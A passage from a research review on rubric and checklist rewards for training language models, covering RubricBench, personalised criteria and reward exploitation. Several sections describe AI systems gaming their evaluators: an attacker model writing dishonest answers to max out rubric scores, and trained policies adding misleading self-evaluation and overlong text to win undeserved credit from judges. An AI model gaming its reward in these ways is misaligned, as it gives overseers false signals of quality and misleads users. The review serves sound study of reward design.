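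The rating test result is also the less reliable one. The test had only 250 responses, and the three experts who scored them agreed poorly, with correlations of 0.35 on the easy instructions and 0.52 on the hard ones. With such noisy scores, a better judge's advantage would be hard to detect. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many checklist items with little relation to the experts' scores closely resembled items that people had written. The experts may have considered these requirements important in principle but given them little weight when choosing an overall score.

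### Why did less accurate scores train a better model?

On RewardBench, Skywork ranked responses more accurately than checklists did. But training with Skywork lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench, while training with checklists improved scores on all five benchmarks. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier research that found a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness in training. This makes the result less surprising, but it does not explain why checklists worked better in training.

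They suggest that one reason is that reward models react too strongly to wording. In one example, they asked for a sentence containing the word "dense" and compared two acceptable replies, both about forests. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. Skywork's scores differed by about as much for a correct Spanish translation and a garbled reply (25.5 and 0.0). This could matter in training, because the researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps in Skywork's scores, and some of those pairs may have differed mainly in style. But we can't tell from a few chosen examples how often this happened. One of the two forest sentences also describes "a thick, lush layer of dense vegetation", which is repetitive enough to deserve a lower score.

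The researchers also selected the checklist pairs by gaps on single criteria, but this probably explains little, since selecting them by overall score hardly changed the results.

The choice of benchmarks explains more of the conflict. InFoBench, FollowBench and IFEval all measure whether a response meets stated constraints, which is almost exactly what a checklist rewards. RewardBench measures which response is better overall, which is closer to what Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure. The conflict largely disappears on these two benchmarks, where Skywork did best. The three methods finished in the same order on Arena-Hard as on Chat Hard, and ArmoRM beat checklists on both AlpacaEval and ordinary Chat. Three scoring methods are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no reason to think that less accurate rankings are better for training a general assistant. None of the five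 benchmarks focused on safety, where checklists ranked responses worst, and the researchers had removed toxic conversations from the training data.

The two sets of results also come from different kinds of checklist. The model that wrote the RewardBench checklists saw no sample responses, whereas the checklists that improved every benchmark were candidate-based. The closest match in the training experiments is the direct checklist, which still beat Skywork on InFoBench and FollowBench, so the difference in method does not explain the advantage on constraints. But training on direct checklists lowered the IFEval score, as training with either reward model did. Only candidate-based checklists gave consistent gains, and Viswanathan and colleagues did not measure how accurately those rank responses.

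Finally, the reward in this experiment only had to choose between two responses from the same 7-billion-parameter model. A scoring method could be good at distinguishing responses from different models, as RewardBench requires, but poor at this narrower task. To test this, researchers would need to collect human judgments on pairs of this model's responses and measure how often each scoring method agrees with them.

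## Where does rubric generation misread the request?

Researchers can measure how much a faulty rubric misleads a judge by keeping the judge and responses fixed and changing only who wrote the criteria. *RubricBench* reports a large test of this kind, with examples of how generated rubrics go wrong.

### The same judge with different rubrics

Each item in the benchmark has a request, two responses and a label showing which response people preferred. The researchers took the pairs from existing datasets and kept only hard ones. A pair could qualify because the request combined several requirements, the rejected response looked better on the surface, or judge models made at least two distinct reasoning errors when comparing the responses. A rejected response looked better if it was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, more elaborately formatted or more confident in tone. General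 chat makes up about 37% of the pairs, coding and science about 24% each, and instruction following and safety the rest.

Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each request. A senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping the criteria they agreed on and removing subjective or non-essential ones. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria. One example in the annotation guidelines, which resembles the Lisbon request, is that a walking tour for elderly people implicitly requires rest breaks and accessible routes.

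Seven judges then chose the better response in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote from the request, and with the experts' rubric. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge's choice matched the human label. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
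| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The experts' rubrics beat the judges' own by 22 to 28 points. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from writing its own rubric, but the other judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points.

Using more compute to generate rubrics did not help. With 32 sampled rubrics per request instead of four, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Extra rounds of refinement changed each judge's accuracy by at most one percentage point. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two of the experts' criteria, chosen at random, and 85.3% with eight.

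The generated rubrics misled people too. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics, but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. The paper does not report their accuracy without a rubric, so some of the 92% may reflect their own judgment.

### Missing requirements

The researchers also compared generated criteria with the experts' criteria one by one, for five ways of prompting a model to write a rubric. Recall is the share of the experts' criteria that appear in the generated list. The OpenRubric prompt is named after the contrastive procedure of Liu and colleagues but, unlike that procedure, shows the model only the request.

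| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Generated criteria with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

The best method, CheckEval, missed nearly half of the experts' criteria, even though it starts from general criteria that people wrote.

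The paper attributes the omissions mainly to implicit requirements. For instance, if someone asks for an explanation of blockchain for their grandparents, the experts would infer that it should avoid jargon. A rubric with criteria only for ledgers, mining and security would favour a technical lecture. This explanation is plausible but rests on examples, because the recall figures do not separate implicit requirements from stated ones.

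Low recall can also mean that a criterion is present but too vague. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which matched the lists, was supposed to count two criteria as equivalent only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses, so "Is the explanation good?" doesn't match a criterion that requires a particular concept. Omitted and underspecified criteria both let bad responses pass, but *RubricArmor* (2026) treats them as separate faults. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that off-the-shelf models often write generic, underspecified rubrics. The matching is approximate, since human annotators agreed with Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 79% of 200 sampled criteria.

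Omissions alone may not explain the accuracy gap. RocketEval recovers 35% of the experts' criteria, or roughly two out of five, but Gemini 3 Flash reached only 56.6% accuracy with its rubrics, compared with 75.4% with two random expert criteria. The extra criteria in the generated rubrics may mislead the judge, or models may recover mainly the obvious criteria, which both responses in a hard pair already meet. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

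### Invented and needlessly strict criteria

*RubricBench* calls the share of generated criteria that match nothing in the experts' list the "hallucination rate". The name is misleading because the rate includes sensible criteria that the experts left out. If a generated Lisbon rubric included a criterion for approximate walking times, and the experts had dropped that item as non-essential, the criterion would count as a hallucination.

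The rate also penalises long lists. Suppose the experts wrote five criteria and a model wrote 15, five of which matched the experts' one for one. The model would have perfect recall and a hallucination rate of 67%. But length can't explain everything, because RocketEval's lists were about as short as the experts' and more than half of RocketEval's criteria still had no match.

Another analysis in the paper gives a better idea of how many criteria are invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 732 generated and 574 human-written criteria from 1 to 5 for necessity and for rigidity. A necessity rating of 1 means the criterion contradicts the request or adds something unmentioned and unnecessary. A rigidity rating of 5 means it leaves no room for variation, often in wording or format.

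| Criteria | Lowest necessity | Highest rigidity | Rigid but unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 10.1% | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| Generated | 17.9% | 12.8% | 13.7% |

By this measure, invented criteria are more common in generated rubrics than in human-written ones, but they are still a minority. The 10% figure for human-written criteria suggests that either experts sometimes add unnecessary requirements too or the rater is too harsh.

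One of the paper's cases is a request for Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries. The generated rubric required a specific library, such as JSqlParser, and a specific code structure. The user had asked for neither, so a working converter built differently would lose marks.

### Impossible requests taken at face value

The person who wanted the SQL converter also asked that it handle every case, which the experts considered unrealistic. The experts' rubric required a response to acknowledge this, define which queries it would support and provide code for those. The generated rubric required the converter to handle every case.

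One response offered a partial converter but claimed it handled everything. The other explained that full coverage was infeasible and proposed a converter for a limited set of queries. The experts' rubric favoured the second, honest response. Under the generated rubric, the judge rejected that response as incomplete and accepted the one with the false claim.

The details of this case are less clear than the verdicts. The partial converter used simple text patterns, so it should also have failed any criterion that required JSqlParser, but the paper doesn't report marks for individual criteria. The paper later uses the same request as an example of a judge misapplying the experts' rubric, but in that example the second response has only comments where the conversion code should be. Either this is a different pair of responses, or the earlier description of the second response's code as functional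 is wrong.

### Missing information filled in by assumption

Another requester wrote, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The request gives no interest rate, and it isn't clear whether 120,000 is a single or annual deposit. A single deposit would grow to about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 519,000 at 5%. Annual deposits would total 3.6 million even without interest.

The experts' rubric required the response to identify the missing information, avoid calculating from guesses and ask the requester for the details. The generated rubric covered whether the arithmetic was correct for whatever rate the response assumed. Under the generated rubric, a response that assumed 3% beat one that asked for the rate, because the second contained no figure.

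The researchers compared pairs and did not train a policy, but the GRPO formula shows how such a rubric could reverse the reward. Suppose a policy writes four responses, three that assume 3% and one that asks for the rate. Suppose also that the generated rubric gives full marks to each correct calculation and none to the question, while the experts' rubric does the opposite.

| Response | Reward, generated rubric | Advantage, generated rubric | Reward, experts' rubric | Advantage, experts' rubric |
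|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the rate | 0 | −1.73 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Assumes 3% (each of three) | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training with the generated rubric would make the policy less likely to ask about missing information, while the experts' rubric would make it more likely to ask. A more accurate judge would not help, because the judge in this example makes no mistakes.

The experts' rubric is also debatable. Someone who wants a rough idea might prefer an estimate with the assumed rate clearly stated and an invitation to supply the real one, but that response would fail the criterion against calculating from guesses. In this pair, the response that asks is labelled as the better one by a human, but the person who typed the request supplied neither the label nor the rubric.

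### Requests that call for a refusal

Generated rubrics did worst on safety. With the OpenRubric prompt, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 25.3% of safety pairs using its own rubrics and in 91.3% using the experts'. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 31.3% with its own rubrics, 95.0% with the experts' and 33.8% with none. Its own rubrics did not improve its accuracy on safety, although they raised its accuracy on chat from 26.5% to 61.3%. There are only about 80 safety pairs, but the differences between generated and expert rubrics are far too large to be chance.

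One request in this group was for a detailed description of a named singer's headless body. The researchers considered this fetishistic content about a real person, and the experts required a brief, respectful refusal. The generated rubric instead rewarded dialogue and sensory detail, so the response that complied ranked above the one that refused.

In this case the generated rubric probably captured what the requester wanted. The experts based their criteria on rules about what an assistant should produce for anyone, and those rules may conflict with the requester's wishes. A rubric writer who sees only the request must already know the rules, which vary between developers. A developer can fix some of these failures by giving the rubric writer its safety policy, but that would not help with the missing interest rate.

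### How the selection of pairs affects the result

Some of the judges' low accuracy comes from how the benchmark was built. The researchers deliberately kept pairs in which the rejected response was longer or better presented, so a judge that favours those features will often choose wrongly. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8% without a rubric, which is worse than guessing. A judge's score on such pairs doesn't estimate its accuracy on everyday requests.

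The selection probably also widens the gap between generated and human-written rubrics, because on easy pairs even a poor rubric would score the better response higher. The comparison is still fair in that every rubric was tested on the same pairs, and the people who used Gemini's rubrics had the same trouble.

*GenRubric* (2026) sampled 700 requests with expert-written rubrics from benchmarks in health, finance, law and research, although the finance and law requests came from subsets labelled hard. For each request, it ranked responses from eight models, once with the experts' rubric and once with a generated one. When the large model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B wrote the rubrics, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.29 (1 means the same order and 0 no relation). The responses may have been close in quality, which would make any ranking unstable. Still, the requests were not chosen for their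 misleading responses, so the low correlation suggests that the mismatch is not confined to pairs selected to fool judges.

### Errors that remain with a good rubric

Even with the experts' rubrics, most of the judges chose the wrong response in at least 15% of pairs. On the 100 pairs that people also judged, Gemini was right 83% of the time with those rubrics, nine points below the human annotators. Some of the remaining errors therefore come from how judges apply a rubric.

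*RubricBench* describes judges that let other qualities outweigh a binding criterion. For a request about generating planets in code, the rubric required a complete replacement for an existing function. The judge noted that one response lacked it, but chose that response anyway because its explanation was better. For another request, the judge counted the criteria each response met and chose one that failed a mandatory requirement. The weighted sum had the same effect when it let the castle plan's other qualities make up for its climb. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) addresses this by labelling each criterion as either a non-negotiable rule or a quality a response can have to some degree.

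The experts' rubric sometimes failed to distinguish between responses. On a request for advice about hydration, both responses met every criterion, so the judge chose between them using a standard that was not in the rubric.

### Rubrics from different models

If models misread requests in different ways, the choice of model to write the rubrics affects what a policy learns. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studied how much five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, differ. Each model wrote rubrics for four datasets, covering dialogue, general instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each rubric applied to a whole dataset rather than a single request, and usually had five to eight criteria.

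When the models were given only a description of the task, 67% to 92% of their distinct criteria matched an item on the dataset's human-written list. In *RubricBench*, only 24% to 46% of generated criteria had a match. The matching rules differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that models are better at listing the general qualities of a good summary or conversation than at identifying what a particular request needs.

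The models' rubrics also emphasised different qualities. For dialogue, GPT-4o's included humour, politeness and creativity, while Llama's included fluency and understanding of context. Siro and colleagues then had other models mark the same responses using each rubric and calculated how consistent the marks were, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). On dialogue, consistency ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria and from 0.40 to 0.78 for GPT-4o's. On biomedical summaries, no criterion from either model reached 0.2, not even "accuracy".

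They conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect". That may be part of the explanation, but the models' scores for biomedical summaries correlated poorly with people's (at most 0.30) even when the models used human-written criteria. Much of the inconsistency may come from the difficulty of judging specialist text. Either way, a developer who uses one model to write the rubric and another to judge can't assume that both will interpret the criteria the same way.

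### Questions that the evidence cannot answer

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, studied impossible requests more systematically and with newer models. They built 169 tasks, each with a question that presses for a definite conclusion and a set of documents that can't support one. The model being tested reads both and writes a rubric. The test then has three steps:

1. An attacker model, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible, whether or not it is honest.
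2. Claude Haiku 4.5 marks this answer and a fixed honest answer against the rubric.
3. Opus 5, now acting as a checker, compares the attacker's answer with a prepared list of what an honest answer must say and must not claim.

The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the list and scores at least as high as the honest one.

One question required a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence from hospital patients. Claude Sonnet, which wrote the rubric, treated the lack of trials as evidence of no effect. Its rubric gave up to 20 of 100 points for answering 0.0% on prevention, because no trial existed, and up to 30 for giving one number without hedging. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest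 answer, which explained that the documents gave no basis for a probability, scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, the attacker's success rate was lowest for rubrics written by Opus 5 (8%) and highest for those written by GPT-5.4-mini (26%). The type of task mattered more than which model wrote the rubric. For three older Claude models, the rate was 52% to 60% when the evidence was insufficient, 16% to 24% when credible sources conflicted, and zero when the documents directly contradicted the question's premise. The savings request fits this pattern, since its difficulty also came from missing information.

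The same model could write a sound rubric in one attempt and a faulty one in the next. Qin and colleagues had Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of 45 especially hard tasks, and on 27 of them the attacker exploited some but not others. An extra instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the exploitation rate on these tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the reduction for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, without correcting for the three comparisons.

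Detailed rubrics were sometimes easier to exploit than a generic one. On 64% of the hard tasks, the attacker exploited a generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers. It exploited seven of the eleven models' rubrics at least that often. Qin and colleagues suggest that the attacker can work out which false claim to make from a specific criterion, such as one that demands a particular figure. The attacker never exploited rubrics based on the prepared lists of honest behaviour on these tasks, but this isn't independent proof of their quality because the checker used the same lists.

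The exploitation rates depend heavily on the checker. The researchers had three models check the same 45 answers, written by a different attacker, GPT-5.5. With the rubrics and scores unchanged, the rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8% to 26% range relies on Opus 5 as the checker, so it could be too low.

An attacker that can read the rubric is also a severe test. In a milder test, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric, and the researchers picked the answer that scored highest on a rubric written by Opus. On 13 tasks, at least one of the five answers was honest, and the top-scoring answer was honest on all 13. On the other five tasks, Sonnet wrote no honest answers. A faulty rubric may therefore do little harm when it is only used to choose among a few ordinary answers, but this test was small and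 involved no training.

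## Do the scores match what the requester wanted?

Annotators usually see the same text as the rubric writer, so both can misread a request in the same way. In the Lisbon request, for example, the rubric writer, the judge and every annotator could agree that the plan must avoid steep hills, even if the grandmother is a keen hillwalker and her family would reject that criterion.

Suppose four out of five people who send this request want a flat route and the fifth wants hills. A rubric that requires a flat route would match the annotators' choice every time but the requester's only 80% of the time. Hiring more annotators would not reveal the gap, because they would all draw the same conclusion from the same words. A good judge that agrees with annotators on nearly 90% of criteria interprets the request much as a careful outsider would, but that interpretation may still be wrong for this requester.

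Benchmarks that separate stated requirements from implied ones also rely on the judgment of people who didn't make the requests. In *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), annotation experts labelled 4,014 criteria for 203 research tasks as explicit or implicit. Hired crowd workers wrote the original requests, a model removed those with unclear intent, and the experts rewrote the rest, sometimes adding requirements to test particular skills. The final requests may therefore not reflect anyone's actual need. The benchmark ranked seven systems in nearly the same order as human annotators did (a correlation of 0.89), but those annotators hadn't made the requests either.

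### Guessing what someone else wants

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) tested how well outsiders guess a person's preferences, treating that person's own answers as correct. Three crowd workers guessed the answer in each of 300 cases and were often wrong. Language models did about as well, and did better when they were most certain.

Outsiders also disagree with one another. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators compared each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or "about the same". They agreed on only 47.4% of the pairs. Two judge models matched individual annotators 59.0% of the time on average. The judges did well by the usual standard, since they agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, but the comparison didn't include users' own judgments.

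One source of error is that people differ in how much they are willing to read. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared users' ratings of their own search conversations with annotators' ratings. The two differed by at least two points in 33 conversations, mainly because users and annotators differed in their patience with the length of the responses. Discussing and revising the ratings brought the annotators' scores closer to the users', but did little to improve agreement on which conversation was better. Agreement on which is better matters more for training, since GRPO and DPO both learn from comparisons.

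Average scores can hide errors about what particular requesters wanted. In *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024), 420 people rated their satisfaction with language models for different types of request, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with a judge's average scores for those types. The judge and the users agreed about which types models handle badly, such as requests for advice. But the correlation compares only averages for each type, so it could be just as high if the judge consistently misread what some users wanted.

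In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) compared judges with requesters more directly. They recruited 21 computer science researchers, who each brought five papers and three questions of their own to a system that writes reports from scientific literature. The system inferred a profile of each person from the papers, proposed ways to tailor the report, and wrote it. The participants approved 73% of the profile statements, proposals and tailored passages. Their most common complaint about the proposals was that they would narrow the report too much.

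The researchers then asked four judge models to predict these verdicts. The judges saw what the user had seen, along with six examples, and answered a question about one quality at a time, such as whether the user would be satisfied with the technical terms. This is close to how a judge marks a single criterion. The test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, and no judge did significantly better than the roughly two-thirds accuracy it would get by always predicting "liked".

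The judges may still have detected some of the disliked outputs. A judge that caught half of them but wrongly flagged a quarter of the liked ones would have the same accuracy as one that always predicted "liked". The study also covers only one system and a small group of freelancers, and Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt or a specially trained judge might succeed. Even so, requesters rarely take part in such tests. Of 31 papers on personalisation at a major language-processing conference in 2025, the researchers found only two that had tested a system with its real users.

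### Criteria written by the requester

Requesters could instead write the rubric themselves. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents software that helps people do this for pieces of writing. The user sets weighted criteria and describes several levels of quality for each. A model scores the draft, explains its scores and suggests edits. It also scores the rubric against a "rubric of rubrics", which the researchers assembled from work on assessment.

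One experiment had 48 people revise texts, and another had 36 people write rubrics. Participants rated the software as more helpful and closer to their own judgment than written feedback from a model or a rubric they could only read. A language model, which the researchers had checked against two experts, scored the quality of the finished work. Only six people did the whole process, writing a rubric and then using it on a text of their choice, and nobody trained a policy on the rubrics. A rubric for judging rubrics can assess whether a criterion such as "Names a café" is clear, but not whether its author really cares about it.

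People may not know their criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed participants changing their criteria as they graded a model's outputs, and called this criteria drift. The participants also graded inconsistently. One remarked that people "know a bad output when they see it." The family in Lisbon might realise they want a taxi back only after reading a plan that ends far from home.

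The paper points out that criteria depend on the particular outputs, so changing the model can change what people ask for. Reinforcement learning changes the model at every step, so criteria that a requester wrote before training may no longer cover what matters in the trained model's responses.

Later work confirms that people's criteria change, but suggests the explanation is more complicated. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found people refining and adding criteria after seeing outputs, and asks whether they were discovering what they wanted or just reacting to the examples. If every sample plan names a café, the family may start to expect one. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two waves and included the same control idea in both, so any change in its rating had to come from the raters. Their standards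 did shift, so a system tuned to the first wave's ratings could appear to improve or decline in the second without any change in quality.

Attune, a scoring tool described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), has users derive criteria from outputs. Its designers warn that this isn't enough, because the criteria must also cover every other output, including unusual ones.

### Criteria drawn from history and feedback

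Developers can also infer criteria from what a person has already written. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which each question comes with a longer explanation by the person who asked it. The criteria are the points in that explanation that the answer should address. The answering model receives the question and the person's earlier questions, but not the explanation. If the Lisbon requester had added that her grandmother walks in the mountains every Sunday, the rubric could reward a hilly route that no annotator would have suggested.

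*Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani, 2026) used these criteria as a GRPO reward. Its method, PR², trains a model to search the person's history before answering.

| Average score on LaMP-QA | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.336 | 0.378 | 0.375 |
| Best rival method | 0.442 | 0.469 | 0.451 |
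| PR², without the non-personalised comparison | 0.439 | 0.474 | 0.446 |
| PR² | 0.481 | 0.526 | 0.495 |

The relative gains over the best rival are 9% to 12%. However, Qwen2.5-32B produced both the rewards and the test scores, and none of the people who asked the questions rated the answers.

It is also unclear why the method works. Nearly all of its lead comes from a step that compares personalised answers with one written without the person's history. The printed formula subtracts both the group's mean reward and the non-personalised answer's reward from each answer's reward. If those were 0.5 and 0.4, an answer would need a reward above 0.9 to get a positive advantage, even though 0.6 would beat the non-personalised answer. If the researchers instead calculated the mean after subtracting the non-personalised reward, that reward would cancel out.

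More information about a person doesn't always help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that simply adding a user's history to a reward model's input made it less accurate. In *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026), which adapts general criteria to 20 personas, performance fell by 4.4 percentage points for personas with frequent interactions and changeable preferences. The paper suggests that these preferences changed before the system had gathered enough reliable evidence of them. The group had only about five personas, so the drop could also be due to chance.

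Criteria can also come from a person's own writing. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, have a model propose criteria from a user's past texts and keep those that the texts consistently meet. They then train the rubric writer to score the user's real text above imitations by other models. The user never confirms the criteria. Balepur and colleagues object that such tests assume a model can't write better than the user. People also want things from an assistant that they don't do themselves. For example, someone who writes two-line emails may want a detailed walking plan.

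Complaints are more direct evidence of what people dislike. In *One Assistant, Many Memories*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 50 real group chats that included an AI assistant. For each open-ended request, the rubric rewards using the relevant facts from the chat and deducts points for failures that members had complained about. For example, one group moved a trip from 1 May to 30 April, so a reminder with the old date loses points. The complaints produced five general types of failure, such as relying on outdated information, so the criteria reflect what members disliked overall more than what one requester wanted. The judge matched the majority of three annotators on 89.3% of 1,152 marks.

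*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns criteria from experts' comments on documents and tests them by using them to predict further comments. The predictions scored an average of 4.9 out of 10, ranging from 2.3 for documents about materials to 8.7 for essays. Feedback therefore seems to reveal much more about someone's criteria in some tasks than in others.

Users can also provide the reward without a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains on the heart reactions that people give to a chatbot's responses. These reactions are the requesters' own judgments, but most responses get no heart, and a heart doesn't show why the user liked the response.

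A requester's first reaction may also be a poor guide to whether the response served its purpose. In *GAUGE* (2026), three annotators rated how satisfied the user would be in 150 conversations with task-performing agents. The agent had failed its task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, nearly the same as the 57.3% failure rate across the whole sample. These ratings again came from outsiders, and a real customer would eventually notice a missing booking, but perhaps only after giving positive feedback.

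### The missing comparison

| Study | Source of the criteria | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Researchers, from users' complaints | The requesters |
| Bai and colleagues | Users, with help from a model | Users rated the feedback, a model scored the work |
| Amirizaniani and colleagues | The asker's own explanation | A model |
| Qiu and colleagues | The user's past writing | A model, with the user's own text as the standard |
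| Hu and colleagues | Chat history and members' complaints | A model, checked by annotators |
| Wang and colleagues | Experts | A model, checked by experts |
| *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | None | The requesters |

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, trained a model on request-specific rubrics and then asked the requesters whether they preferred its responses. *P-GenRM* (2026) comes close to testing the scoring step. It infers criteria for each user and predicts that user's preferences, using data from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, where people judge answers to their own prompts. Ordinary reward models trained for the same test were right only 63% to 71% of the time, so individual choices are hard to predict. But P-GenRM uses a user's earlier preferences, while most rubric writers have only the request.

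An experiment that filled the gap could work as follows:

1. Recruit people who need an answer that week. Each writes down what the answer is for before seeing any response.
2. A model writes a rubric from the request alone, annotators write another, and the requester corrects a copy of the model's version.
3. Two policies answer the request, one trained on generated rubrics and the other on a reward model's scores. The requester and the annotators separately choose the better response without knowing which policy wrote it.
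4. The requester chooses again after using the answer, in this case after the walk.

The researchers would measure how often each rubric prefers the same response in a pair as the annotators do, and how often it prefers the same one as the requesters. If the generated rubric agreed with the annotators much more often than with the requesters, that would suggest that the rubric and the annotators misread requests in the same ways. The requesters' choices would also show which reward produced the more useful model, and their repeat choices would show how stable those judgments are.

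The main obstacle is the number of requests needed. If two rubrics pick different winners in a quarter of the pairs, detecting a five-point difference in accuracy would take roughly 800 requests. The 21 participants in Balepur and colleagues' study contributed about 63 requests.

### Common criteria or individual ones?

Some researchers would answer that a rubric should contain only what any competent reader would infer from the request. Training covers many thousands of requests, and criteria that change with each person's mood or history could teach the policy conflicting behaviors. *ARBOR* (2026) warns that separate rubrics for each query may conflict when training search agents, and merges them into shared criteria. *LIFESEARCH* similarly keeps subjective preferences optional. People can also inspect common criteria, and developers can use them to refuse what a requester shouldn't get.

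Personal rubrics can't teach the policy to tell apart people who send identical requests, unless it also receives information about them or can ask them questions. Suppose five people send the Lisbon request word for word, each with a personal rubric. Four rubrics give full marks to a flat route and none to a hilly one, and the fifth does the opposite. The policy receives the same text each time, so a flat route earns 0.8 on average and a hilly one 0.2. Training then makes flat routes more likely, just as a single shared rubric would.

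The opposing view is that intent belongs to the individual, so someone has to ask each requester for their criteria or confirm the criteria with them. On this view, the common rubric fails the fifth requester every time, and its high agreement with annotators hides the failure. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,985 user profiles, using cases in which an individual's choice went against the community's consensus. Because they selected for such cases, the benchmark doesn't show how common they are. A personal rubric could also favour a response that a common one marks down, such as a flat route with an optional climb to the castle.

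People may not want to make the effort to confirm criteria. Participants in Balepur and colleagues' survey disliked follow-up questions because they had to explain their needs again for every query, and preferred a lasting profile that they could edit. But in tests with simulated users, proposals tailored to a profile contradicted the question more often than generic ones did.

The two views conflict less if the policy can ask the requester questions. Some evaluations currently discourage asking. In *LIFESEARCH*, GPT-5.6 Sol and another agent sometimes asked a follow-up question, but the test provided no reply, so the run could end with no report to mark. *When and What to Ask* (2026) instead uses rubrics to train models to ask. In one example, the researchers removed facts from a medical question about a sick child, such as the child's exact age and diet, and used the missing facts as the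 criteria. For the grandmother in the Lisbon example, a similar criterion would be "asks whether she is comfortable with hills". Any competent reader could write it without knowing her, and it would help her whether or not she likes to climb.

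## What happens when a model is trained hard against a rubric?

A policy can raise its reward by exploiting a judge's mistakes or a gap in the rubric. One early sign of this was that policies in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* wrote overviews instead of answers. He and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick learned to write overlong responses and add text that misled the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues describe some of this text as wordy self-evaluation meant to convince the judge that the response was good. A policy writing a Lisbon plan could do the same by ending it with "This route meets every need of an elderly walker."

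These reports rest on examples and don't show how common the problem is. Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to measure it.

### How often the judge gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other training settings the same. GPT-4o-mini gives more false passes but costs much less, which is partly why developers use judges like it.

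Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 new prompts in its subject. The training judge marked the responses, and so did a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge passes it in this test but failed it in the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel considers undeserved:

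exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge at first passes only the word limit in the Lisbon rubric. At the next test, the plan includes "a gentle stroll through Alfama" with benches and a café, and the judge passes everything. The newly credited criteria are steep hills (weight 1.0), rest stops (1.0) and the café (0.3). If all three panel members reject the hills criterion and accept the others, the exploitation rate is 1.0/2.3, or 43%. If even one member accepts the hills criterion, the rate is zero. Because a criterion counts as exploited only when all three members reject it, the measure probably understates exploitation.

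| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
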